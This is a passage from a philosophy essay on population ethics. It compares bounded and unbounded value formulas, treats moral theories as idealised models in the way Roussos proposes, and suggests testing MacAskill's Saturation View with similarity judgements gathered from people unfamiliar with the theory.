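| Number of copies | n^0.699 | 9n/(n + 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 100 | 25 | 8.3 |
| 1 million | about 15,600 | just under 9 |

The first formula has no upper limit and the second does, so they have opposite implications for fanaticism. To choose between them, we would have to use our judgements about a million copies, which are our least reliable, given how little people's answers change with the number of birds or lives at stake.

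Joe Roussos argues in *Modelling in Normative Ethics* (2022) that much moral philosophy is best understood as modelling of the kind scientists do, with deliberately idealised representations. Representing each person in a population by a single number is a bit like assuming a frictionless slope in physics. On this approach, one odd result need not refute a model, which may still be useful for the cases it was meant for. This seems a sensible way to treat the nine-cell grid, which is not meant as a literal picture of all possible experiences.

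The comparison also suggests a test that scientists use, in which they change a model's idealisations and see which results remain. For example, a gamble needed a four-in-nine chance to beat a sure outcome worth 4 only because of the size of the grid, so that figure means nothing outside it. But in any version with a floor under value, added suffering can count for very little, so MacAskill can't dismiss that result as a product of the model's simplicity.

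Unlike a physicist, a moral philosopher can usually test a model only against other moral judgements, which the model may have influenced. Someone who has spent years with a theory may come to find its conclusions obvious, and if the theory itself caused that change, their agreement is not independent support for it.

One remedy is to get some of the evidence from people who don't know which answers the theory requires. The Saturation View avoids the Repugnant Conclusion only if barely good experiences are less varied than very good ones. MacAskill leaves open whether an independent notion of similarity could support the map of experiences. We could ask people who have never heard of the Repugnant Conclusion to judge how alike various experiences are, and build the map from their answers. If barely good experiences turned out to cover a small part of it, that would support the view, because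 the answers could have come out otherwise.
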